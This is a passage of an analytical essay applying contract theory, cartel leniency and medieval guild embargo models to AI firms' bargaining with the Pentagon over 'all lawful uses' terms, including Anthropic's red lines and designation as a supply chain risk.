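Once the buyer has its first supplier, it can pay much less for the next. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies one party that makes contracts with many others, when each contract affects those who haven't signed. Suppose two firms each get 5 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 0. A firm that supplies gets whatever the buyer pays it.

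Suppose the buyer offers each firm 1. If each expects the other to refuse, both refuse, because 5 is better than 1. If each expects the other to accept, both accept, because 1 is better than 0. The buyer can't be sure which will happen. To be certain that both accept equal offers, it would have to pay each firm more than 5, or more than 10 in total.

Unequal offers let the buyer guarantee that both firms accept at about half the cost. In this divide-and-conquer offer, the buyer proposes to pay the first firm 5.1, which it accepts whatever the second does. The second firm would then get 0 by refusing, so it accepts 0.1. The buyer has spent 5.2 to end a joint refusal that was worth 10 to the two firms. With a holdout penalty of 3, the second firm would get −3 by refusing, so it would accept terms that cost it up to 3, such as a contract priced below its own costs. The buyer's net outlay could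 then fall to a little over 2.

The buyer also has to decide whom to approach first. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* works out the best order for a large class of such games. The buyer ranks the agents by a weight that reflects how strongly each one's payoff responds to the common outcome. It then starts with the lowest-ranked agent. If one of the two firms valued joint refusal at only 2, the buyer would first offer that firm 2.1, and the firm that cared more would then accept almost nothing.

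The method can succeed even when the buyer couldn't afford to compensate everyone it needs. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) studies a monopolist that asks its customers to promise not to buy from a new competitor. Like the AI firms, the customers would all be better off if they refused together. Suppose the monopolist has 100 customers and keeps the competitor out if 90 sign. The monopoly earns the monopolist 10 per customer but costs each customer 14. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost the monopolist 1,260, more than the 1,000 it earns from the monopoly.

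But suppose the monopolist approaches customers one at a time, in public, and 70 have already signed. It needs 20 more. Paying those 20 their full 14 each would cost 280, less than the 300 it stands to earn from the 30 who haven't signed. Everyone can work out that it would pay this if it had to, so the next ten customers can't save the competitor by refusing, and they sign for nothing. The same reasoning applies to the first 70. Once everybody expects the scheme to succeed, no single refusal can stop it, so they all sign for nothing too.

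### When the offers fail to divide

Rasmusen and colleagues note that the scheme is unlikely to work if customers can easily talk to each other. It also fails if the competitor can survive on a single customer. Every customer can then let the competitor in, so each demands the full 14, which is more than the monopolist can profitably pay. In a 2000 reply, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley accepted corrections from the economists Segal and Whinston and stressed that this kind of exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. Red lines are harder to sustain because they may need every supplier to refuse, whereas the competitor in this case needs only one customer to refuse.

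Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that the effect of forbidding unequal offers depends on whether agents become more or less eager to deal when others do. In the two-firm example, each firm becomes more eager once the other signs, because refusing alone achieves nothing. But refusing alone may benefit a firm that gains customers by being the only holdout, as Claude did in the app stores in February 2026. If refusing alone were worth 4 rather than 0, the second firm would demand more than 4, and the buyer's total bill would rise from about 5 to about 9.

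Secrecy can also defeat the method. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if each agent sees only its own offer and an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. If both firms expect a joint refusal and the buyer secretly signs the first for 5.1, the second still values its own refusal at 5 and turns down 0.1. To sign the second firm cheaply, the buyer therefore has to let it know that the first has signed, even if the terms stay classified.

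Better coordination among the firms is only a partial defence. In *Contracts and externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2006) assume that the agents never fail to coordinate, so the buyer can't exploit their mutual suspicion, but the buyer can spread its offers over time. If it can approach each agent only once, it starts by making good offers to several agents simultaneously. It then signs the rest one by one, on terms close to the worst they could get by staying unsigned. If it can return to agents who refused, they can sometimes delay it, but they all sign in the end. The result assumes that staying unsigned is worth less as more of the others sign, so it doesn't apply to a holdout whose position improves when its rivals sign.

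Laboratory experiments support much of this theory. In Landeo and Spier (2009), also titled *Naked Exclusion*, one participant played the monopolist and two others played the customers. When the monopolist had to make both customers the same offer, letting the customers exchange non-binding messages reduced exclusion and led the monopolist to offer better terms. When it could make different offers, it responded to the messages with divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion became more likely again. According to the working-paper version, secret offers weakened the monopolist's power to exclude, which fits the theory about private contracts. In a later experiment, *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), monopolists who approached customers one after the other excluded the competitor significantly more often than those who approached them together.

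A rule that every supplier gets the same terms would therefore protect a common limit better than a promise among the firms to keep talking. The Pentagon's all-lawful-uses clause applies to every contract but doesn't guarantee equal terms, because prices, volumes, access to classified networks and negotiated safeguards can still differ from firm to firm.

### Bribes that nobody receives

So far the buyer has paid the first firm. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, describe a ruler who prevents cooperation with bribes he never has to pay. They wanted to explain how rulers like Mobutu in the Congo and Trujillo in the Dominican Republic could plunder their countries for three decades with so little support.

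In their model, two groups of producers can remove the ruler only if both agree. After one group proposes removal, the ruler can make the other a counteroffer before it answers, funded by taxing the group that made the proposal. For example, using numbers that satisfy the paper's equations, each group gets 2 per round if untaxed. At the ruler's preferred tax rate of 50%, the ruler collects 1 from each group, and each is left with 0.5 because people also work less.

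If the groups removed him, each would get 2 in every round. To prevent it, he offers the second group a round without tax plus the 1 that he takes from the first group, for a total of 3. Afterwards he taxes the second group as before. Taking the bribe is better for that group if:

3 + 0.5δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2 / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is 0.4 or less. The first group foresees that the second would take the bribe, so it never makes the proposal, and the ruler keeps the money. If he also receives 1 per round in foreign aid, he can offer 4, and the bribe works for any δ up to 0.57. Above these values, he stays in power only by lowering taxes enough that the groups no longer want to remove him.

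A similar expectation could stop AI firms from ever agreeing on a limit. A firm thinking of proposing one might expect the government to offer its rivals a better deal before they replied. The firm would then say nothing, and outsiders would see neither a proposal nor an offer. This makes the theory hard to test, because firms that don't want a limit would also say nothing.

The result depends on the ruler being able to make his counteroffer in time and to tax or reward each group separately. Acemoglu and colleagues chose their cases because no institution there restrained the ruler, whereas a US department has to follow procurement rules, spend only what Congress provides and answer to courts. These constraints make a quick, tailored counteroffer harder, though the government can still single out one firm, as it does with a supply chain risk designation. The ruler is also more limited when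 the groups are patient. A large productivity gap between them limits him too, because the more productive group has more to gain from his removal and costs more to buy off.

### Resisting a leader who plays favourites

Cason and Mui's *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012) tested a game of this kind in the laboratory, with groups of one leader and two followers. The leader could take 6 points from one follower, of which 3 were lost, the leader kept 2, and the other follower received 1. Each follower could then resist at a cost, but resistance worked only if both did so. The follower who had received the point would lose money by resisting, so a purely selfish one never would, and the victim would have no reason to resist alone.

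The new experiments involved 378 people at universities in the United States and Australia, and the analysis also used an earlier study of 144 people. Some groups changed members every round, while others stayed together for 50 rounds. In some versions, the two followers could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, but they were not bound by what they said. The table shows how often leaders took points in the later rounds.

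| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Below 45% |

Repetition alone helped, but leaders still took points about two-thirds of the time. They took points more often, 79.8% of the time, in groups that stayed together for eight rounds. In groups with a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round, they did so 87.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in groups that changed every round.

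Repetition worked poorly because the leader could also use it to target followers who had resisted. In nine cases in the eight-round games, only the favoured follower resisted the leader's first attempt. In eight of those cases, the leader made that follower the next victim. Cason and Mui then shuffled the followers' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Favoured followers resisted 30% of the time instead of 13%, and joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%.

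Messages helped mainly when they came from the favoured follower. If that person didn't announce an intention to resist, joint resistance occurred at most 4% of the time, whatever the victim had said. If both announced it, they resisted together in 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the version. The victim obviously wants to resist, so a message saying so adds little, but the victim needs to know whether the favoured follower will give up their profit.

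Among AI companies, the favoured follower is the firm that could take over a refusing rival's contract. It can't hide its identity from the government, and a private understanding with the rival about which work to refuse could bring an antitrust case. AI firms therefore largely lack the two conditions that helped the students most. The firm could still support its rival publicly, but the government would see the statement and could respond to the firm that made it. The experiment also gave the leader no legitimate reason for taking the points, whereas a defence ministry may sincerely believe it is buying what the country needs.

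### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have used the prisoner's dilemma against cartels for decades. Under a leniency programme, the first member to report the cartel escapes punishment, while the others pay the full fine. This gives each member a reason to defect before the others do, and the state spends little of its own money.

The first two-firm example, with the firms now fixing prices, shows how strong this can be. Keep the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and add a fine of 5 and a 20% chance per round that the authority discovers the agreement, so that taking part costs each firm 1 per round on average, even in the round in which one of them undercuts. A firm that reports the cartel as it undercuts escapes its own fine and makes its partner's certain. Assume that two firms that both compete from the start pay nothing. At δ = 0.8, the confidence a firm needs in its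 partner changes as follows:

| Policy | Threshold for δ | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.5 | 14% |
| Fines only | 0.67 | 50% |
| Fines, with immunity for the first to report | 0.75 | 86% |
| Fines, immunity and a reward of 2 | 0.83 | None suffices |

Immunity raises the threshold only modestly, and at δ = 0.8 the cartel remains an equilibrium. It mainly weakens trust, because a firm whose partner reports it now loses 5 instead of an average of 1. A state could do something very similar by threatening every refusing AI firm with a holdout penalty and sparing whichever signed first. This too would cost little, since sparing a firm costs less than rewarding it.

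Leniency may also encourage firms to form cartels, because it lowers the fines they can expect to pay, as Motta and Polo point out in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003). They find it useful mainly because it makes convictions easier when an authority has limited resources. Spagnolo, in *Divide et Impera* (2004), argues for going beyond reduced fines and rewarding the first firm that reports with money from the other firms' fines. The reward has to be limited to the first firm, because partners could otherwise report together and share it.

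The evidence from actual enforcement is favourable but indirect, since nobody can count the cartels that escape detection. Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) uses 20 years of US cases and a model of how cartels form and fail. It estimates that the stronger leniency policy the US adopted in 1993 cut the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%.

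*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) compares these policies in a laboratory experiment where participants set prices in repeated markets and could form illegal cartels. Fines without leniency for members who reported the cartel reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices of those that formed. Members reported partners who undercut them, accepting a fine themselves to punish the partner, which gave them a stronger way to enforce the agreement. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but the surviving cartels were more stable. When the first member to report also received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

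## Can firms make the buyer pay for punishing one of them?

In both divide-and-conquer offers and leniency programmes, the state sets the terms and firms respond. But a government that buys AI also needs it, so firms can threaten to withhold it. If they all stopped selling whenever the government mistreated one of them, punishing one supplier would mean losing them all. Foreign merchants in medieval Europe used this threat against rulers who robbed them, and scholars still disagree about what made it work.

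### A ruler who can cheat any merchant

A medieval ruler profited from foreign merchants by taxing their trade. Once they had arrived with their goods, he could also cheat them by seizing the goods or by collecting the tax without paying for protection. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published a model of this problem in 1994, and *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif 2006) presents it alongside the history.

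If x merchants come to the city in a round, their trade is worth f(x). This total rises with the number of merchants up to an efficient level, x*, where one more merchant adds nothing. The ruler taxes a share τ of the trade and protection costs him a share c, while the merchants have costs of their own, a share κ. If he cheats a fraction ε of them, the payoffs for the round are:

Ruler: (τ − c(1 − ε)) f(x)

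Each protected merchant: (1 − τ − κ) f(x) / x

Each cheated merchant: −(τ + κ) f(x) / x

Suppose, for example, that f(x) = 2x − x²/100, so the value of trade peaks at 100 with 100 merchants. The tax is 20% and protection costs 10%. The ruler's discount factor is 0.6, so an income of 1 per round, starting next round, is worth 1.5 today. A cheated merchant never returns, but everyone else does.

| Merchants | Value of trade | Ruler saves by cheating one | Ruler later loses |
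|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.152 |
| 80 | 96 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.0015 |

With 20 merchants, the ruler does better by protecting them all. The same is barely true with 50. With 100, leaving one unprotected saves him about 67 times what he loses, because the hundredth merchant adds almost nothing to trade. At the efficient level of trade, a more patient ruler behaves no better, because each merchant in the model is vanishingly small and losing one doesn't hurt him in any later round.

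Victims warning their friends doesn't help in the model either, as long as the number who hear is proportional to the number cheated. The ruler can cheat so few merchants that even their friends are a negligible share of his trade. With exactly 100 merchants, however, there is a limit to how few he can cheat, and the threat works once nine stay away for every one cheated.

The limit matters because AI suppliers are few and large. If four trading houses each sent 25 of the 100 merchants, cheating one house would save the ruler 2.5. The later loss would be worth 0.94 if that house left alone, but 3.75 if a second left with it. A few large suppliers could therefore deter the ruler even if some of them stayed, provided those that stayed didn't expand to fill the gap.

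### Why a wider boycott leaks

A guild can turn one merchant's grievance into everyone's. In the model it announces an embargo when it learns of cheating, and the more merchants the ruler cheats, the likelier it is to find out. Suppose its chance of finding out equals the share of merchants cheated. Cheating one merchant in a hundred then saves the ruler 0.10 but carries a 1% chance of losing all future trade, which is worth 15 to him. The expected loss of 0.15 is enough to deter him. In general, a complete embargo works if:

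c ≤ δ(τ − c) / (1 − δ)

But merchants also need a reason to observe the embargo. In this equilibrium they stay away because they expect the ruler to cheat anyone who comes, and he would, because he expects no more trade whatever he does. Greif finds this implausible because a ruler desperate for trade would surely welcome merchants who broke the embargo and treat them well. Farrell and Maskin raised much the same objection to grim trigger.

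Breaking an embargo is also unusually profitable. With 50 merchants in the city instead of 100, each does 1.5 units of trade instead of 1. They are also safe, because with so few merchants, each one's own threat to leave is enough to keep the ruler honest. Robbing some merchants therefore makes his promises to the rest more believable. In the example, a leaky embargo cuts his income from 10 to 7.5 per round, a loss worth 3.75. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of about 0.04, less than the 0.10 he saves by cheating, so he cheats.

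A leaky embargo can still be enough for other values of the tax, the cost of protection and the discount factor. Where it isn't, the guild must be able to punish members who trade during the embargo. Greif argues that many guilds could, because they controlled valuable rights at home, such as a monopoly on retail trade in their town, and could expel a member who disobeyed.

The embargo that German merchants imposed on Bruges in 1358 shows how outsiders can undermine an embargo and how the threat of exclusion can keep members in it. In 1280 most foreign merchants had left the city together over its abuses. After they came back, Bruges respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local association could not control German merchants elsewhere. By 1358 the German towns had formed the Hansa, a trading league that threatened any town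 or person who broke the embargo with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, a member of the league, which refused them, and to Kampen, a non-member, which accepted. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

Of the two towns, only the one the Hansa couldn't expel took the offer, as the theory would predict. But Bruges now faced a league of towns rather than just the Germans who happened to be in the city, so we can't separate the effect of discipline from the effect of the group's size.

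A ruler might even want foreign merchants to be this well organised. If they can retaliate, they can believe his promise of safety, and more of them will come. Greif uses this to explain why powerful rulers gave them the right to organise. A government that wants firms to build expensive systems for it has a similar reason to accept some limit on its power to punish them.

### Two challenges to the guild model

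Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that merchants didn't need to discipline each other. They note that embargoes usually followed a ruler's refusal to pay compensation and ended when he paid. They build the demand for compensation into the guild's strategy, which changes how the ruler treats merchants who break the embargo.

Suppose the ruler has cheated all 100 merchants and the guild demands 16.7 in compensation before anyone returns. Fifty merchants offer to trade anyway. If he deals honestly with them forever, he earns 7.5 per round, worth 18.75 in total. If he takes their tax without protecting them, pays the compensation next round and gets all 100 merchants back, his total is 20. He would therefore cheat the fifty. Knowing this, they stay away, so the guild has no boycott-breakers to punish.

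The guild must control its membership. Without a limit, merchants would keep arriving beyond the efficient number, and a rival guild that formed during an embargo could replace a guild of the wrong size. The ruler must also be willing to leave merchants outside the guild unprotected.

Von der Fehr and Harbord also found that the victim's own boycott fails only under a certain assumption about costs. The original model assumes that a ruler who cheats a merchant saves the average cost of protecting one. If he saves only the extra cost of protecting the last merchant's trade, cheating the hundredth merchant saves him 0.001 and later costs him 0.0015, so a boycott by that merchant alone deters him. They accept that the original result still holds if rulers seize goods outright, as the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, did to Genoese merchants in 1340. That case also shows that it is dangerous to settle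 for a promise, because the Genoese went back in 1344 after he offered compensation, and many of them lost their goods or their lives.

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, reject the historical account. They point out that most guilds were associations of local traders who paid their own ruler for a monopoly, and only a minority set up branches abroad. Rivalry between guilds also caused much of the violence that guilds supposedly protected merchants from.

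In their alternative model, a guild solves a tax problem. Suppose a ruler could raise 16 from trade in a bad year and 40 in a good one. The two are equally likely, and he can't tell which kind it is. A tax collector who colludes with the merchants can always report a bad year, so the ruler gets 16. The collector is too poor to buy the right to the tax in advance. But a guild of merchants can pool its money, pay 12 beforehand and 16 afterwards, and keep the monopoly profits. The ruler then gets 28, the full average. Consumers generally lose, because prices stay at the monopoly level.

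This is strong evidence against the claim that guilds in general arose to keep merchants safe abroad. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a disciplined league could coerce Bruges, and the same guild could do both. Greif himself writes that the Hansa later crushed competing groups of traders. The strongest part of his argument is that a boycott deters a ruler only to the extent that he can't replace the people who join it. The need for internal discipline is less certain, since it depends on what the ruler gains by cheating and what the guild demands afterwards.

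Dessí and Ogilvie raise an objection that applies more strongly to AI firms than to medieval guilds. The model assumes that a merchant who stays away gets zero, which was reasonable for foreigners, who could take their goods to another city. Local merchants lived under the ruler's power, so he could punish them for boycotting him. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are all American companies. If they refused to sell to the US government, it could still regulate, investigate or blacklist them, so they might face the holdout penalty instead of getting zero.

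### What makes a line clear enough to defend

Before firms can respond together, they have to agree on what the government may not do. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Because citizens are in different positions, it is hard for them to agree on which acts to resist without coordinating. A limit on government lasts only if officials find it in their own interest to respect it.

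A written rule helps everyone react at the same point. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that the framers of the US Constitution designed its clause on taking private property partly for this purpose.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, work out what such a rule needs, using a seller who may break its contracts with two buyers. A one-round boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as a breach, so a common rule will rarely match either view exactly. Suppose a buyer loses 1 by joining a boycott, and protection against everything it considers a breach would be worth 1 per round from the next round on. With a discount factor of δ = 0.6, that protection is worth 1.5 today, so the buyer will join only if the rule provides at least two-thirds of it.

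The rule must be public, and each buyer must know that the other is using it. It must be stable, free of contradictions, and general enough for buyers to predict how it will apply to new cases. Someone with recognised authority must settle doubtful cases neutrally and give public reasons. The rule must also serve every participant whose help the boycott needs, because either buyer can make the boycott fail by staying out.

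The other side also has to gain something. In *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, Leeson and Suarez (2016) point out that a ruler will risk rebellion if a charter leaves him too little power to be worth keeping. King John abandoned the original charter of 1215 within 90 days, whereas the reissued version, completed in 1225, lasted. Leeson and Suarez argue that only the reissued charter was clear and public, benefited both sides and served every group whose support a rebellion would need. But Henry III was still a minor in 1225, so the later charter also restrained a weaker king.

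Anthropic's red lines do badly by these standards. People can disagree about whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and the other firms don't all care equally about that limit. A line about how the government treats its suppliers might do better. For example, firms could hold that the government may buy elsewhere when a supplier refuses a term, but may not restrict that supplier's business with others. Even a firm that accepts every current term has some interest in this rule, since it may object to a future term. Altman opposed the government's exclusion of Anthropic while his own company was signing a contract.

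But a government must be able to exclude suppliers that endanger national security, and it can describe almost any exclusion in those terms. Somebody would have to distinguish real security exclusions from punishment. Courts are the obvious choice, but the two that ruled on Anthropic's designations reached opposite results under different laws, so a rival deciding whether to join a costly protest would have had no single ruling to rely on.

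### How badly does the government need each supplier?

A medieval trading city needed merchants from many regions because each group brought different goods. But leading AI models do many of the same jobs, and a firm with enough computing power can serve more users by running more copies of its model. One firm that keeps selling might therefore replace much of what the others withhold.

In the example, a ruler who cheats everyone saves 10 and then faces a complete embargo that costs him 10 per round. If a substitute replaces part of that income, the embargo deters him only if the substitute provides less than a third of the normal amount. If he can replace all of it, the embargo costs him 6 when replacement takes one round and 9.6 when it takes two. His loss exceeds the 10 he saved only if replacement takes three rounds or more, which brings the loss to at least 11.8.

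The Pentagon's search for a replacement for Claude gives some idea of how long the delay is in practice. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Claude was the main AI system on the department's classified networks and deeply built into the Maven Smart System, a platform for running military operations. Three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the department began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) with 25 heavy users. It was still testing in June, and nobody outside the department could say which model would replace Claude or how soon.

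So even a lone supplier had some leverage for at least three months, mostly because the department would have to rebuild its systems around another model. A buyer has to do that work only once. If the department also learns to switch between models easily, its next dispute with a supplier will do it less harm.

An embargo can't stop the government from using an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download and run, because the developer can't take the copies back. Such a model is more likely to be good enough for translating or summarising documents than for the most difficult cyber operations, where a small difference in ability could decide the result. The government could also train its own model and stop relying on other companies' models altogether, but it would need chips, time and researchers, many of whom work for those companies.

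A supplier's leverage also depends on where its model runs. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off access at once. If a copy already runs on a military network, refusing to cooperate may deprive the buyer only of updates and technical help, and the effects build slowly.

To a defence ministry, this leverage is a danger, because soldiers may depend on a system that a company could withdraw during a war over a dispute they have no part in. The more effective a joint threat became, the stronger the government's case would be for buying from several suppliers, keeping copies of the system under its own control or passing a law against such threats.

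### Who could discipline a firm that kept selling?

Medieval guilds could punish members because authorities at home had given the guilds something they could take away from members. Those authorities sometimes also defended the guilds abroad. Dessí and Ogilvie describe how the merchant guild of Barcelona kept its privileges in Tunis and Alexandria between 1250 and 1264 because its own king, James I, used diplomacy and military threats. American AI firms can't rely on their home government in the same way, because it is also the buyer they would be resisting.

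The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing the industry has to a guild. Its stated aims are to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and support the use of AI on large social problems. In 2025 its members also agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, much as the guilds gathered and spread news. But none of these functions involves calling an embargo, setting terms for government contracts or fining a member that signs one.

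Expulsion would be a weak punishment, because a place in these exchanges is probably worth far less to a firm than a large government customer. The forum also has no power over companies that don't belong to it. xAI, one of the three candidates to replace Claude, wasn't among its founders.

Von der Fehr and Harbord's version of the guild needs only shared information, a demand for compensation and control over membership. The forum could in principle announce that a member had been treated unfairly and name the compensation due, if competition law allowed its members to act on the announcement. But the scheme works only if a firm that keeps selling expects the government to treat it unfairly too. In the example, the ruler prefers cheating the fifty merchants only narrowly, by 20 to 18.75, and that margin shrinks to zero as the merchants who break the embargo become able to replace the rest.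 A government that could get most of what it needed from one willing AI firm would have good reason to treat that firm well.

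## What did AI firms do when the Pentagon demanded all lawful uses?

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude for anything the law allows. The Pentagon already had similar contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals, so it would still have suppliers if Anthropic refused.

### Four contracts with much the same wording

The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of AI tools in areas from logistics to warfighting. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing the government. All four companies promised access to their best language models, briefings on how those models performed, and advice on the Pentagon's AI strategy. The Pentagon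 could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced.

All four contracts also listed autonomous systems among the areas in which the parties would refine the models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that such close cooperation cast some doubt on the limits the companies had supposedly set. But "autonomous systems" could include a drone that finds its own way home as well as a weapon that picks its own targets, and only the weapon would cross Anthropic's red line.

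Two of the firms had already dropped wider limits. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in 2024, and in 2025 Google reversed its ban on using AI for surveillance or for technologies designed to injure people.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's history with the military. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

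Both bans were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Once Claude ran on a Pentagon network, the company couldn't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no direct way of finding out.

### Three months of bargaining

The Pentagon demanded all lawful uses during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued over the red lines by email and traded draft contract language. The emails became public in one of Anthropic's lawsuits at the end of June, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026).

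Amodei argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never anticipated, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be so grave. In a January 15 email, he wrote that both limits came from how the models fail, not from a judgment about how the military runs its operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

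One of Anthropic's offers may have done it more harm than good. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon could call Anthropic in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably take it to mean that an operation might have to wait for a vendor to answer a call. Michael later described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations.

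On January 9, Hegseth made the demand a rule for every AI contract. The dispute was also becoming public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies, and discussed the subject in a New York Times interview in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that many other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies if it did not accept all lawful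 uses by 5:00 p.m. on February 27.

Hegseth also said he could instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and using the act would have implied that it was too important to do without. Still, they gave Anthropic little reason to hope that refusing would lead to nothing worse than losing the contract.

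### From the deadline to the designation

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

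The government's central purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company as soon as possible. Before a court stepped in, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

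The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum setting out the risk on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the letter announcing its exclusion the same day. A March 5 order gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

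### What the other suppliers signed

OpenAI's deal dates from the day of the deadline. The Intercept obtained an amended contract dated February 27, under which OpenAI engineers would work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help staff use the system. The government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight". Altman called the deal "definitely rushed" and within days promised to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of US citizens. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibits using the system for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions.

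Google and xAI also agreed to put their tools on classified networks. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced a wider group of suppliers for those networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, while DW counts seven, without Oracle. The announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use", and The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. But the deals may have differed, since one supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

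| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms | Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ruled out | Lethal autonomous warfare, mass surveillance of Americans | By OpenAI's account, mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | Unlawful ones |
| Source of the limit | The contract, whatever the law allows | The contract, alongside the all-lawful-uses clause | The law |
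| Control of safeguards on classified networks | The Pentagon, once it had the model | OpenAI, by its own account | Papers unreleased as of September 2026 |
| If the military crossed the line | Anthropic could neither see it nor stop it | Depends partly on the redacted oversight section | Papers unreleased as of September 2026 |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement protected people better than Anthropic's had. The claim has some basis. Anthropic had a written promise but no means of enforcing it. The military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything. If OpenAI really does control its own safety software, as it says, it could refuse a request that Anthropic would never have known about.

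Amodei thought the claim was false. In a February 27 memo to his employees, which leaked a few days later, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it "straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, which is a reason to give his opinion somewhat less weight. Still, if OpenAI's own account is right, the contract allows all lawful uses but also forbids mass surveillance, and the wording that might show which lawful programmes it forbids is secret.

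In two other documents in the set, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. The documents are therefore not evidence that OpenAI agreed, but they do suggest that the Pentagon cared about the model's refusals as well as restrictions in the contract.

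This makes OpenAI's description of its deal harder to interpret. A vendor that can block requests through its own software has more practical power over military users than Anthropic ever had, and the Pentagon said it could not tolerate Anthropic having such power. Perhaps OpenAI's control is weaker than it sounds, or perhaps the Pentagon will accept a vendor's safeguards as long as the vendor first concedes that the law sets the limits on use. The unredacted contract might show which is true.

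### What rivals and their staff did for Anthropic

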